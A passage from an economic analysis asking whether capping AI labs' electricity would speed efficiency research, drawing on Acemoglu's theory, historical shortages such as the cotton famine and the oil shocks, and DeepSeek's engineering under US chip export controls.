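|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 80 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 200 | 67 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 33 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 25 | 20 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

In every row, the gain from electricity technology doubles relative to the gain from chip technology, as the direction result implies. The absolute gain from electricity technology rises until electricity accounts for half of the combined value, then falls because the lab has so little power that a percentage improvement in using it produces little extra output. The gain from a better algorithm falls at every step, because a 1 per cent improvement always adds 1 per cent to a shrinking output.

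Labs are probably near the top of the table, because electricity makes up about 7 per cent of the yearly cost of a 1 GW site on Epoch AI's figures. If σ is 0.5 and a lab keeps its chips, its power would have to fall to about a thirteenth of its starting level before further cuts lowered the return to saving electricity. The theory therefore predicts faster research on electricity-saving technology specifically, under any cap a lab is likely to face.

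Scarcity also speeds up innovation that moves work from the scarce input to another one. In an example from Acemoglu, a minimum wage raises pay from 4 to 5 units and employment falls by almost half. The level of a technology that shifts tasks from workers to machines then rises from 0.75 to 0.80. Total output can still fall, because a small advance in technology has to offset a large loss of workers. A lab could similarly pay experts to write training examples instead of having a model generate and filter millions of them.

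In this model, a high price for an input has the same effect as a shortage if it reduces use of the input by the same amount and some further conditions hold. But higher electricity prices would barely reduce an AI lab's electricity use.

### How fast extra computing loses its value

The last table values every unit of output equally. If a lab's first gigawatt does its most important work and its tenth does something marginal, a lab with less power has more to gain from each unit it recovers. A simple value function allows for this:

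value = (A·E)^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

*A* is the effective compute the lab gets from each unit of electricity, including gains from better algorithms, and *E* is the lab's electricity. The parameter γ measures how quickly extra effective compute loses value. At γ = 0, each added unit of effective compute is worth as much as the last. At γ = 1, the function becomes the logarithm of A·E, so each doubling of effective compute adds the same value. The function is an illustration with one input and an assumed shape, not an estimate of how any lab values compute.

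A 1 per cent rise in efficiency, *A*, adds value in proportion to (A·E)^(1−γ), where *E* is the power supply. Halving *E* multiplies this added value by 2^(γ−1) and the value of one more megawatt by 2^γ.

| γ | Value of one more megawatt after power is halved | Return to a 1% efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | × 0.5 |
| 0.5 | × 1.41 | × 0.71 |
| 1 (logarithmic) | × 2 | unchanged |
| 2 | × 4 | × 2 |
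| 3 | × 8 | × 4 |

A cap raises the return to efficiency only if γ exceeds 1. The shadow price of electricity must more than double when the power halves, because the lab then has only half as many megawatts to improve. This agrees with Acemoglu's condition, since one more unit of electricity is worth A^(1−γ)·E^(−γ), which a higher A lowers only when γ is above 1.

People in the industry often describe labs' demand for computing as unlimited. In this illustration, such demand may mean that a power cap weakens the incentive for efficiency research rather than strengthening it. If each additional unit of computing were always worth the same to a lab, γ would be zero, and halving the power would halve the return to efficiency research. A lab with γ at 2 also always wants more computing, but the total it can gain has an upper limit.

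The evidence on the value of γ for AI labs is mixed. OpenAI's revenue stayed at about $10 billion per gigawatt from 2023 to 2025 while its capacity grew, as it would if γ were near zero. But the market for AI grew at the same time, so the constant ratio does not show what an extra gigawatt would have earned in any one year. The formula in Bornstein and Bedi's cap-and-trade proposal suggests a larger γ, because its error term, −x⁻ᵏ, has the same shape as the value function with γ equal to 1 + *k*. If *k* is 1, halving the operations would double the return to efficiency. But a lab's income need not follow its error rate, and customers may pay a great deal to have the last few errors removed.

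Prices for computing capacity allow a rough test of whether a power cap makes efficiency gains more valuable. Suppose a lab would run 2 GW without a cap but can get only 1 GW. A method that needs 10 per cent fewer operations would save the uncapped lab $1.7 billion a year, at Epoch AI's figure of $8.5 billion per gigawatt. Under the cap, the same method frees 0.1 GW, which is worth more than $1.7 billion a year only if a gigawatt is worth more than $17 billion a year. OpenAI's average revenue and the ordinary rent of about $12 billion are both below that threshold. The rent of up to $50 billion that labs pay for a large cluster available soon and the estimate of $100 billion from sales to software developers are both well above it.

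The high figures are prices for capacity needed quickly, so γ probably exceeds 1 when a shortage is sudden. A lab loses a lot if it can't deliver a service it has promised customers or match a rival's model soon enough. Over several years, though, it can change its plans and drop its least valuable work.

The effect also depends on how many labs the cap covers. If only one lab is short of power, its rivals keep the price of AI services down, so the capped lab sells less at the same price and its γ is close to zero. If the cap covers the whole industry, prices rise. Customers who keep buying despite the higher prices will spend more in total, which gives every lab a stronger reason to serve them with fewer megawatts. If many customers leave, total spending falls and the incentive weakens.

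Even with a high γ, a lab does not make up for all the missing power. Suppose the cost of reaching efficiency level *A* rises with its square, and γ is 2. If the cap halves the lab's electricity, the best response is to raise *A* by 26 per cent, which leaves effective compute 37 per cent lower than before. The size of the shortfall varies with these assumptions, but some shortfall remains as long as each further improvement costs more than the last. A lab that restored all its effective compute would value another unit no more than before the cap, but would pay more to obtain it through research.

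### If the number of researchers is fixed

These calculations assume that a lab can expand or shrink research on one technology without affecting research on the others. A lab that cannot quickly hire more good researchers has to move them from other work to expand a line of research. The relative return on each line then matters more than the absolute return, so efficiency research can speed up even when a cap makes all research less valuable.

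Suppose a lab has 100 researchers, half working on saving electricity and half on improving chips in other ways. Progress in each line grows with the square root of the number of people working on it, because extra people increasingly duplicate one another's ideas. With σ at 0.5, a cap that halves the power doubles the relative return to saving electricity. The lab then does best with 80 researchers on saving electricity and 20 on other chip improvements. Progress on saving electricity becomes 26 per cent faster, and progress on other chip improvements becomes 37 per cent slower.

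The cap has redirected research and sped up one kind of efficiency gain, but it has not increased the lab's total research effort. A report that covered only the faster progress in energy efficiency would therefore omit the progress lost in the work that researchers left. That loss is larger if the 30 people who moved had been working on better algorithms, which save both chips and power.

Acemoglu's theorem assumes that progress in one technology does not hold back progress in another. Without that assumption, an advance in one technology may cause a larger setback in another, so the theory makes no general prediction about the overall pace of innovation. The 2010 paper also extends the model to an economy with several industries, where the same shortage can speed up innovation in some and slow it in others.

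### Efficiency that labs buy from chip makers

A lab short of power can ask Nvidia for more efficient chips, but Nvidia decides what to develop by looking at all its customers. A cap on a single lab would hardly affect that decision.

If the cap covers the whole industry, both forces in Acemoglu's 2002 theory affect the chip maker. Customers with a fixed number of megawatts will pay more for a chip that does twice as much computation per joule. But they can power fewer chips if each draws as much as before, so the chip maker may have fewer sales over which to spread the cost of a new design. A supplier with many uncapped customers has less reason to change its plans.

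The main model in the 2010 paper fits this arrangement well. In it, one company invents a technology and sells machines that contain it to many competing firms. The inventor collects only part of the benefit, so it invests less in research than would be best for the economy. If scarcity pushes it to invest more, the extra benefit exceeds the extra cost. An industry-wide cap could therefore lead to chip improvements that were already worth making. The labs would still be short of power until the new chips arrived, and would then pay the chip maker's price for them.

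### Labs that already search hard

A lab that develops its own methods keeps much of the benefit, so it already has good reason to look for savings. Acemoglu also models firms that choose their own level of technology and have already found the one that maximises output after research costs. At the original supply of inputs, a small change from that level gains nothing, since any worthwhile improvement would already be in use. Scarcity can still change what such firms do, but only as an adjustment to worse conditions. Acemoglu applies this reasoning to Habakkuk's history. If British firms were already choosing well, the American methods would have lowered their output net of costs, because labour was less scarce in Britain.

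Hicks had drawn a similar distinction between inventions that are profitable only at the new prices and those that would have been profitable at the old prices too, had anyone known of them. Running twice as many chips at low speed to save power is worthwhile only under a cap. But a lab would benefit at any time from discovering how to train the same model with half the operations. Only this second kind of invention supports the hope that a cap leads to progress a lab would otherwise have missed.

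Firms might miss such discoveries for two reasons. The first is that they learn from one another. In another version of Acemoglu's model, each firm's technology makes the others more productive, but firms ignore this benefit to others when they decide how much research to do. A shortage that pushes them all to do more research can then raise total output. The shortage must affect the whole industry to produce this gain, since a limit on one firm that already maximizes its profit cannot raise that profit.

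Second, firms search selectively. Rosenberg argues that firms always want to cut costs, but that this goal is too general to guide engineers, so they tend to work on whatever most obviously holds them back. At the Paris Exposition of 1900, Frederick W. Taylor and his colleagues exhibited a new steel that cut hard metal at 80 to 100 feet per minute, when the previous limit for heavy cuts had been about 22. Existing machine tools were too weak to use it, so their makers redesigned the frames, drives and controls. The new gear systems turned out to be useful well beyond the original problem.

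Rosenberg found the same pattern in strikes. When boiler-makers in Manchester stopped work, their employer, William Fairbairn, developed a riveting machine, which he patented in 1837. By Fairbairn's account, two men and a boy could fix as many rivets with it in an hour as three men and a boy had fixed in a twelve-hour day. A machine that good would surely have been profitable before the strike, so Fairbairn had been missing a better option until the strike made him look for one.

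Whether a power cap would do the same for an AI lab depends on what the lab has overlooked. Even without a cap, cutting operations by a given percentage is worth about 16 times as much as cutting electricity alone by the same percentage, so labs have little reason to neglect algorithmic efficiency. Their engineers are more likely to have left good ideas for saving electricity untried. Under a cap, they would probably find more new ideas for saving power than for improving model design.

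Rosenberg defended only the claim that new constraints have sometimes been beneficial. He did not think hardship is generally good for invention, and he cautioned that historical examples prove nothing by themselves. He wrote that economists would need to understand creativity and social systems much better than they did to say when constraints are beneficial.

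## What happened when other industries lost an input

Rosenberg's examples are inventions that worked, and there is no record of the strikes and shortages that led to nothing. Later economists have tried to avoid this problem by studying shortages that arose for reasons unrelated to technology. They compare inventions that a shortage should have encouraged with similar ones that it should not have affected. Most of these studies count patents, which are a good measure of what inventors worked on but a poor measure of how much production improved.

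### British cotton mills in the American Civil War

In 1860 Britain's cotton mills bought 77 per cent of their raw cotton from the American South and 17 per cent from India. After the Civil War began in April 1861, the Union navy blockaded the Southern ports, and the mills' output fell by as much as half. India's share of British cotton imports reached 74 per cent in 1862.

Indian cotton was difficult to use. Its small seeds clung to the fibre, and the saw gins that removed seeds from American cotton cut the Indian fibre shorter. Middlemen added dirt and salt water to make it heavier. The mills therefore needed better gins, better machines for opening the tightly packed bales, and better carding machines, which clean and align the fibres.

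*Necessity is the Mother of Invention* (Hanlon, 2014) compares British patents from 1855 to 1876 for these three types of machine with patents for 19 others used to prepare and spin fibre. During the war, patents for the three types rose by a factor of 3.1 to 3.5 relative to the rest. Their share of the total rose from around 5 per cent before the war to a peak of more than 15 per cent in 1863, then fell to 6 per cent by 1867. With only three types of machine in the affected group, the result could be due to chance, but it is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level even under a very cautious test. Patents that their owners later paid to renew, a sign of quality, rose at least as much, though that estimate is less certain.

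The response was fast. Patents for carding machines rose first, because engineers could modify parts of existing machines. Dobson & Barlow, a large machine maker in Bolton, took orders during the war to alter at least 1,085 carding machines. Patents for gins didn't peak until 1863 or 1864. Dobson & Barlow had made no gins before the war, and then went through four designs in four years.

Inventors worked on Indian cotton, which had become relatively abundant, rather than simply looking for ways to save cotton. Combing machines also wasted a great deal of cotton, yet patents for them did not increase. Prices fit this account. Indian cotton at first became cheaper relative to American cotton, as expected when it was easier to get, but its relative price began to recover in October 1862 and was back at its pre-war level in 1863. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton had also become more plentiful relative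 to American cotton, but their markets were too small to attract inventors, and their relative prices stayed low.

Indian and American cotton were close enough substitutes for Acemoglu's theory to predict this shift to the abundant input. An earlier estimate of their elasticity of substitution is 1.96, and Hanlon's rough estimates are above 5.5. Chips and electricity replace each other far less easily, so the cotton case is a poor guide to how a lab would treat them. Power from on-site gas engines is a closer parallel to Indian cotton because it directly replaces power from the grid. If inventors followed the cotton pattern, they would make on-site power cheaper and quicker to install, which would ease the shortage without making AI more efficient.

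The new machines seem to have worked. Hanlon estimates that mills wasted 22 per cent of the Indian cotton they used in 1862 and between 15.5 and 17.9 per cent by 1866–68. The calculation assumes that the switch to Indian cotton caused the whole rise in waste at the start of the war. Hanlon leaves open a rival explanation, that manufacturers improved their machines mainly through practice in making them.

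### American energy use after the oil shocks

Fossil energy resembles a data centre's electricity more closely than cotton does, because businesses cannot easily replace it. *Energy-Saving Technical Change* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2012) studies the United States from 1949 to 2009 using a formula like the one for chips and electricity, with fossil energy as one input and a combination of capital and labour as the other. It estimates the elasticity of substitution between them at 0.0044, statistically indistinguishable from zero. When oil prices jumped, businesses could do very little within the year to use less energy for the same output.

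Hassler and colleagues then calculated the level of energy-saving technology from output *Y*, energy use *E* and energy's share of national income:

A_E = (Y / E) × (energy share / γ)^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is a constant. When σ is close to zero, so is the exponent, and A_E is almost the same as output per unit of fossil energy.

| Period | Price of fossil energy | Yearly growth in energy-saving technology |
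|---|---|---|
| 1949–1973 | falling | 0.15% |
| 1973–1981 | sharply higher | 3.69% |
| 1982–1998 | falling | 1.80% |
| Late 1990s–2009 | rising | 2.35% |

The gain was about 34 per cent in the eight years after the first oil shock, compared with 4 per cent in the previous 24 years. The trend changed around 1973, but the improvement took years to build up and continued after prices had fallen. *When Extreme Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, Clancy's review of research on innovation in crises, also finds that much of the benefit came well after the energy crisis had passed.

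*Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2021), the later, published version of the study, kept the main findings. There was very little substitution between energy and other inputs in the short run, and energy-saving progress took off when the oil shocks hit. Over the long run, new technology allowed the economy to replace a good deal of energy with other inputs.

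Progress in saving capital and labour slowed as energy-saving progress accelerated. In the 2012 version, each percentage point lost from the yearly growth of capital- and labour-saving technology went with a gain of 1.23 points in energy-saving technology. This trade would have slowed output growth overall. Energy took roughly 5 per cent of national income, so 1.23 points of faster progress in saving it would add about 0.06 points to output growth, while losing one point on the other 95 per cent would subtract about 0.95. But the slowdown in saving capital and labour began around 1970, slightly before the first oil shock, so the shock cannot have caused all of it.

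Känzig and Williamson, in *Unraveling the drivers of energy-saving technical change*, used quarterly data up to 2022 and found an elasticity of 0.026, again close to zero. A shift from steel mills to offices would also raise output per unit of energy, but the share of services grew steadily and did not jump in the 1970s. To test the role of prices more directly, they isolated unexpected rises in energy prices and traced their effects over the next ten years. Energy-saving technology improved significantly, but only after a lag. Output began to fall after about a year, and progress in saving capital and labour slowed.

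Energy price shocks explained about a third of the variation in energy-saving technology after eight years. Most of the rest came from advances unrelated to energy prices, which were especially important in the 1990s and early 2000s, when the government ran efficiency programmes such as Energy Star. Prices mattered most in the 1970s. The oil shocks therefore sped up energy-saving progress, but a simple comparison of the years before and after 1973 overstates their effect.

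Känzig and Williamson also give a reason to doubt that energy research slowed other research by drawing researchers away from it. When energy-saving technology advanced for reasons unrelated to prices, progress in saving capital and labour dipped only briefly. The longer slowdown after a price shock may have come more from the accompanying recession. A power cap could also hurt a lab's other research by reducing its revenue, even if no researcher changed projects.

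### When an input becomes abundant

The spread of electricity to American farms is the reverse case. Fewer than 10 per cent of farms had electricity in 1930, and most of those were in counties close to cities with demand for power. *Directed Technical Change: Evidence from U.S. Rural Electrification* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2026) studied rural counties from 1910 to 1950. It compared crops that had needed a lot of energy before electrification with crops that had needed little, in counties near a hydroelectric plant and in counties further away.

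Farmers and inventors near the plants both shifted towards energy-intensive crops. In a county within 70 kilometres of a plant, a crop that was 10 per cent more energy-intensive gained about 0.04 extra patents every five years. The number is small because patents for a single crop in a single county were rare. A disproportionate share of the extra patents involved electricity, and many of those came from new inventors working alone. The effect was stronger in places that already specialised in energy-intensive crops.

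Abundant electricity therefore led inventors to work on products that used it. If scarcity has the opposite effect, an AI lab short of power might drop the products that use the most electricity, and its researchers would stop improving them. This would change what the lab researches without reducing the electricity any product needs.

Other evidence from farming suggests that inventors try to save the scarce input. Fiszbein and colleagues cite a 2023 study by San of the end of the Bracero programme, which had brought Mexican labourers to American farms. With fewer workers available, inventors turned to the tasks that needed the most labour. The two findings are compatible, since in both cases inventors concentrated on the work in which the changed input mattered most. A lab under a power cap would similarly concentrate on the work that uses the most electricity, provided it decides to continue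 that work.

### Chinese firms under American export controls

In June 2007 the United States restricted sales to China of 59 categories of goods with both civilian and military uses. Officials had proposed 77 categories but dropped 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese manufacturers that had imported goods in the controlled categories with those that had imported only goods in the dropped ones. The table shows how far the two groups had diverged by 2013.

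| Outcome | Change relative to comparison firms |
|---|---|
| Imports of controlled goods from the United States | −89.5% |
| Imports of controlled goods from all countries | −55.4% |
| Research and development spending | +49.1% |
| Patent applications, all fields | +41.3% |
| Patent applications related to controlled goods | +65.1% |
| Patent applications in other fields | +41.6% |
| Inventors named on patent applications | +30.4% |
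| Sales | −3.4% |

Within two years, firms were more likely to do any research, and they remained so. Patents in unrelated fields also rose, so these firms seem to have increased their total research rather than just moving existing researchers to work on the missing goods. This is some of the best evidence that losing an input can raise the overall rate of innovation.

The domestic suppliers of the controlled goods responded more narrowly. Their patents related to those goods rose by 361 per cent, while their other patents did not change significantly. The percentage is large because the suppliers had filed almost no related patents before, and the increase is about 0.07 applications per firm each year. Liu and colleagues had to identify the suppliers from 2014 tax records. Firms that had developed a good replacement for an American product by then were more likely to appear in those records,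 which may exaggerate the effect.

The results for the importing firms have weaknesses too. When the study paired each firm with a very similar one, the increase in patents remained but the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant. Officials had also kept controls on the goods with the clearest military value, and China may have wanted to develop those anyway. Copying is a less likely explanation, because the number of patents that the authorities later granted also rose. It is still unclear whether the extra patents made the firms more productive.

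A different kind of restriction had the opposite effect. The US government's Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods and technology. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) identified 182 listed Chinese firms in a global patent database and compared those listed from 2013 onwards with similar unlisted firms in the same sector. After listing, a firm filed 9.9 per cent fewer patents. The drop was 14.0 per cent when patents were weighted by how often later inventors cited them, so the quality of the inventions fell as well as their number.

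The decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Listed firms without such partners patented more than before, apparently because they began filing in years when they would otherwise have filed nothing. A revised version of the paper, by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2025), attributes the decline primarily, rather than entirely, to firms with American partners. Listed firms found more collaborators in advanced Asian economies, but these did not make up for the Americans they had lost. Firms with the most earlier patents suffered less, as did those in sectors that depended less on foreign technology.

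The two studies' results may differ because the firms in them lost different things. The 2007 importers lost a product but kept their engineers and foreign research partners. A listing applies to the company itself, so Americans become reluctant to work with it at all. Cao and colleagues found a similar split across technologies. Chinese firms patented slightly more if the sanctioned fields had drawn on inventions from their field, much like the suppliers in the 2007 study. Firms that had built on the sanctioned fields' inventions patented less.

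Other causes may explain part of the difference. Listed firms were already unusually active inventors before the sanctions, so they had less room for easy growth than an ordinary manufacturer setting up its first research team. A firm that loses foreign customers also has less reason to file patents abroad, and one under sanctions may prefer to keep its inventions secret. Not every study of targeted firms finds a decline. Research by Anwar found that targeted Chinese companies became more innovative if they had relied on American imports, which again suggests that losing goods is less damaging than losing partners.

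Firms have little need to invent a replacement if they can buy one. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) covers trade in chips and chipmaking equipment from 2017 to 2024. American controls reduced American chip exports to China by 21 per cent, but other countries' exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose by 66 per cent, an increase visible after about eight months. In 2007, by contrast, other countries had not replaced the lost supply, so the importers had a stronger reason to do research.

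A lab under a power cap is more like the 2007 importers than like the listed firms. It can still read papers, hire people and work with other companies. But it can also rent computing capacity or buy generators, which weakens its reason to do research.

### When scarcity changed the direction of research

Inventors need to believe a shortage will last. The American Civil War was temporary, but many people in Britain doubted that the South could grow as much cotton afterward without slavery. In August 1862 *The Economist* wrote that Southern production might be smaller and costlier for a long time, possibly permanently. Hanlon considers such expectations important to decisions to invest in new machines. AI labs in late 2026 have less reason to expect a lasting shortage.

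For a shortage to speed up invention, inventors also have to know how to solve the problem it creates. Clancy notes that the covid-19 vaccines rested on decades of earlier research, and that wartime radar and the atomic bomb relied on prewar science. The cotton machines fit the same pattern on a smaller scale, since inventors improved the familiar carding machines quickly and gins more slowly. An electricity shortage is therefore more likely to lead an AI lab to savings its engineers already have in mind than to a new theory of learning.

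For a shortage to induce research, it must also leave researchers the means to do it. A machine maker in Bolton could design a gin without a steady supply of American cotton, but the listed Chinese firms lost some of the people they had been inventing with. AI researchers are more exposed than the machine makers because their experiments run on the electricity that is in short supply.

### Whether the overall rate rose

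The evidence that scarcity increased total innovation is weaker. During the cotton shortage, the total number of patents for preparing and spinning fibre rose, so the new gins and carding machines did not simply displace other spinning inventions. But the inventors may have come from other industries, and a loss of a few dozen patents spread across every other field in Britain would be too small to detect. The oil shocks are evidence against an overall increase, since progress in saving capital and labour slowed when energy prices rose.

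American aircraft factories in the Second World War are a more encouraging case. After 1943 they kept raising production even though their use of labour and equipment was growing more slowly or not at all. Clancy describes a 2022 study by Ilzetzki, who found that manufacturers became more productive when they received more orders, and that those closest to full capacity improved most. They improved largely by adopting methods already proven in other industries, such as production lines and outsourcing. A lab might find similar savings in how it schedules and runs its chips, but it can adopt a known method only once. The aircraft makers were also short of capacity because the government was buying more planes than ever, and those orders paid for the improvements, whereas a power cap doesn't bring a lab more orders.

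None of these cases supports the strongest claim, that better methods make up for the missing input while the shortage lasts. British mills produced far less during the war, American output fell after energy prices rose, and the Chinese importers sold slightly less than comparable firms despite their new patents. The mills recovered almost immediately after the war ended, even though American cotton remained scarce until 1870. Better machines for Indian cotton probably helped, but the mills also had more cotton to spin.

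## What chip-restricted Chinese labs did, and whether the restrictions caused it

Chinese AI labs are the closest example of AI developers losing an input they need. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and Chinese labs have since built strong models with far less computing power than their American rivals have. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* argues that the restrictions forced Chinese engineers to innovate and may have accelerated China's progress.

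These labs are short of chips, not electricity. Tencent researcher Yao Shunyu listed electricity among China's strengths at a Beijing conference in January 2026 (translated in ChinaTalk, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026). But either shortage leaves a lab with less computing power than it wants, so the Chinese case can help show whether having less leads labs to find efficiency gains they would otherwise have missed.

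### What the controls restricted

At first the controls mainly limited how fast chips could exchange data. After the October 2022 rules, Nvidia designed the H800, a version of its H100 that was legal to sell in China. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that NVLink, the connection between chips in the same server, was cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second. Nvidia also reduced the chip's speed in 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for AI. In the arithmetic used for AI training, the H800 matched the H100, as RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) points out. Chinese labs could therefore buy chips that trained AI as fast individually as those in American labs, but they had more trouble getting many chips to work together.

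The United States banned sales of the H800 to China in October 2023. Chinese labs could still buy the H20. RAND rates its computing performance as 6.7 times worse than the H100's, though its fast memory suits it to running trained models. Further rules in December 2024 restricted high-speed memory. For a lab without a stockpile, the main problem had changed from slow connections between chips to a lack of fast chips.

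DeepSeek, a Hangzhou lab that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, trained its V3 model in late 2024 on 2,048 H800s. Its network design could have connected 16,384 chips, but DeepSeek's own engineers, Zhao and colleagues, write that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the number to just over 2,000. DeepSeek therefore had to work with a small cluster as well as slow connections.

### How DeepSeek-V3 worked around its hardware

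A conventional language model uses all its parameters (the numbers it learns in training) to process each token (a word or part of a word). V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks called experts, of which it uses eight for each token, plus one more expert that it uses for every token. V3 therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Training it takes about 250 billion operations per token, according to Zhao and colleagues, compared with 2,448 billion for the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which uses all of its 405 billion parameters.

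This saving in arithmetic requires more communication between chips, because the experts sit on different chips and each token's data has to travel to its experts and back. DeepSeek (2024) found that V3's chips would need about as much time for communication as for computation. Doing one after the other would have left the chips idle about half the time.

DeepSeek's engineers wrote a scheduling method called DualPipe so that chips would spend less time waiting for data from each other. Training sends each batch of text forward through the model to make predictions, then backward to work out how to adjust the parameters. DualPipe pairs the forward pass of one batch with the backward pass of another, so a chip can compute for one while data for the other is in transit. Nearly all the communication then happens during computation, but each chip group has to hold two copies of its share of the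 parameters.

The engineers also reduced the traffic between servers. NVLink inside each eight-chip server carries about 160 gigabytes a second in practice, while the network between servers carries 50 per chip. They spread the experts across eight servers and let each token use experts on at most four of them. A token's data crosses the slower network once for each server it uses, and NVLink then passes it to any other chips there that need it. Each token therefore needs at most four crossings, instead of the eight it would need if it used eight experts on eight different servers.

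Tensor parallelism, a common technique, splits a single calculation across several chips, which then have to exchange results constantly. Zhao and colleagues avoided it in training because the H800's reduced NVLink bandwidth made it inefficient. Without tensor parallelism, each chip had to hold more data, so they saved memory in other ways, such as recalculating some intermediate results instead of storing them.

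DeepSeek also reduced the memory V3 needs to generate text. A model normally stores data about every earlier token so it does not have to reprocess the whole text for each new one. V3 stores a compressed version of this data, which takes about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for the large Llama model. For a text of 128,000 tokens, the data takes up 9 gigabytes instead of 66.

Finally, DeepSeek trained V3 mostly with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which saves memory and computing time. But 8-bit numbers cover a narrow range, so one unusually large value can make the rest less accurate. The engineers scaled the numbers in small groups to limit these errors, and frequently moved running totals to a more precise part of the chip. In tests on two smaller models, the training loss stayed within 0.25 per cent of the 16-bit result.

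| Method | What it saves | Connection with the export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Arithmetic | Indirect, through the limited number of chips |
| Compressed attention memory | Memory | Indirect, through the limited number of chips |
| 8-bit training | Arithmetic and memory | Indirect, through the limited number of chips |
| DualPipe and the four-server limit | Waiting for data from other servers | Weak, because the H800's cut affected links inside a server |
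| No tensor parallelism | Traffic inside a server | Direct |

Only the last method is a clear response to what Nvidia removed from the H800. The four-server limit would have worked better with full-speed NVLink, because data would have moved faster within each server. The other methods would help any lab that wants to get more out of its chips, which makes them more valuable as research but weaker evidence that the controls caused them.

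### What $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek reported these figures for V3's training.

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 an hour is an assumed rental price. DeepSeek stated that the total leaves out earlier research and experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. Allen told Congress that there were hundreds of these experiments. Allen also says that the figure leaves out post-training, but DeepSeek's table includes 5,000 hours of it. Those hours are probably too few to include the training of R1, another DeepSeek model, whose outputs V3 learned from in post-training.

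V3's final training run used a small part of DeepSeek's computing capacity. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei cites reports that the company had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion. If the reports are right and all the chips were as fast as the H800, they could have completed V3's training in less than two and a half days.

V3 was cheap mainly because it needed few operations per token. At 250 billion operations per token, pretraining took about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, which works out to roughly 390 trillion a second on each chip. That is about 40 per cent of the H800's peak in 16-bit arithmetic, an ordinary level for a large training run, even though 8-bit numbers could in theory have doubled it. DeepSeek's work on communication therefore kept a cluster with slow connections from falling below the normal level, but did not make the chips unusually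 productive.

### Efficiency methods in 2026

Labs now use models for long tasks that may require referring back to hundreds of thousands of tokens. In a standard model, the work for each new token grows with the length of the text before it. DeepSeek (2026) redesigned how its V4 series handles that earlier text. Some layers merge the stored data for every few tokens into one entry, then use only the most relevant entries. Others merge much longer stretches of text and use all the resulting entries. Both kinds of layer also keep the most recent tokens uncompressed.

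With a million tokens of text, the larger model, V4-Pro, needs 27 per cent of the operations per token that its predecessor V3.2 needed, and 10 per cent of the memory for stored text. It does so despite using more parameters per token. The smaller V4-Flash needs 10 per cent of the operations and 7 per cent of the memory. DeepSeek chose the longest texts for this comparison, and the savings are smaller for short ones.

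V4 also stores its experts' parameters as 4-bit numbers. On current chips this saves memory but does not speed up the arithmetic, though DeepSeek calculates that future chips could make these operations a third more efficient.

DeepSeek also improved how it overlaps communication with computation. V4 handles its experts in small groups, so the chips can start on one group while data for the next is still arriving. This made ordinary inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as a strong version without the overlap, on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. DeepSeek now advises chip makers not to keep adding bandwidth once there is enough for communication to finish during computation. But the method keeps every part of the chip busy at once, and DeepSeek found that chips then often have to slow down to stay within their power limits.

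Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, used a training method called Muon to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. Its chief executive, Yang Zhilin, told the January conference that Muon had doubled token efficiency, meaning a model needs about half as much text to learn the same amount. He also described Kimi Linear, a design in which the computation for each new token does not keep growing with the length of the text. He said it runs 6 to 10 times as fast as standard attention and does better on long tasks.

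Alibaba has concentrated on using less precise numbers in its Qwen models. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution who testified to Congress, says it has moved aggressively to 4-bit versions, and notes research showing that very low precision makes the models worse. Moonshot also built its reasoning model Kimi K2 Thinking to run on 4-bit numbers. American labs and chip makers are moving to 4-bit formats too, but Chan considers efficiency "a much more central part" of research at Chinese labs, "largely out of necessity".

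### What people at the labs say

ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates an interview that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave in July 2024, five months before V3. Liang said the company's problem was bans on advanced chips and had never been money. Asked why DeepSeek designed its own architecture instead of copying Meta's, he said the company needed new model structures to get stronger models from limited resources.

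Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, made the argument more directly at the January 2026 conference. Lin estimated that American labs have 10 to 100 times as much computing power, and said Chinese researchers sometimes feel that rich labs waste it on training models that turn out to be useless. Lin argued that a poor lab has to design its algorithms and computing systems together, while a rich one has little incentive to. For example, Lin said Alibaba's team could not run every experiment on a model with 7 billion parameters, so it used one with 1.8 billion.

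The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) supports the controls but concedes that they forced DeepSeek to look for tricks to make the most of its hardware. It argues that American researchers, with plenty of chips, were free to work on other problems and produced the first reasoning models.

But the best-documented origin of a DeepSeek method does not fit very well with the idea that scarcity drove the research. Liang confirmed that the compressed attention memory in V3 began with a young researcher who had reviewed how attention methods were developing and had the idea of designing an alternative. DeepSeek then formed a team that spent months getting it to work. The chip shortage apparently did not prompt the researcher's idea, though it may explain why DeepSeek put so much effort into developing it.

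Lab leaders also have reasons to emphasise the shortage, since doing so makes their results look more impressive and supports requests for money or looser controls. Still, Lin and Liang describe specific choices that make sense for a lab short of computing power, and their accounts are fairly good evidence that scarcity affected what their researchers worked on.

### Did research across China change?

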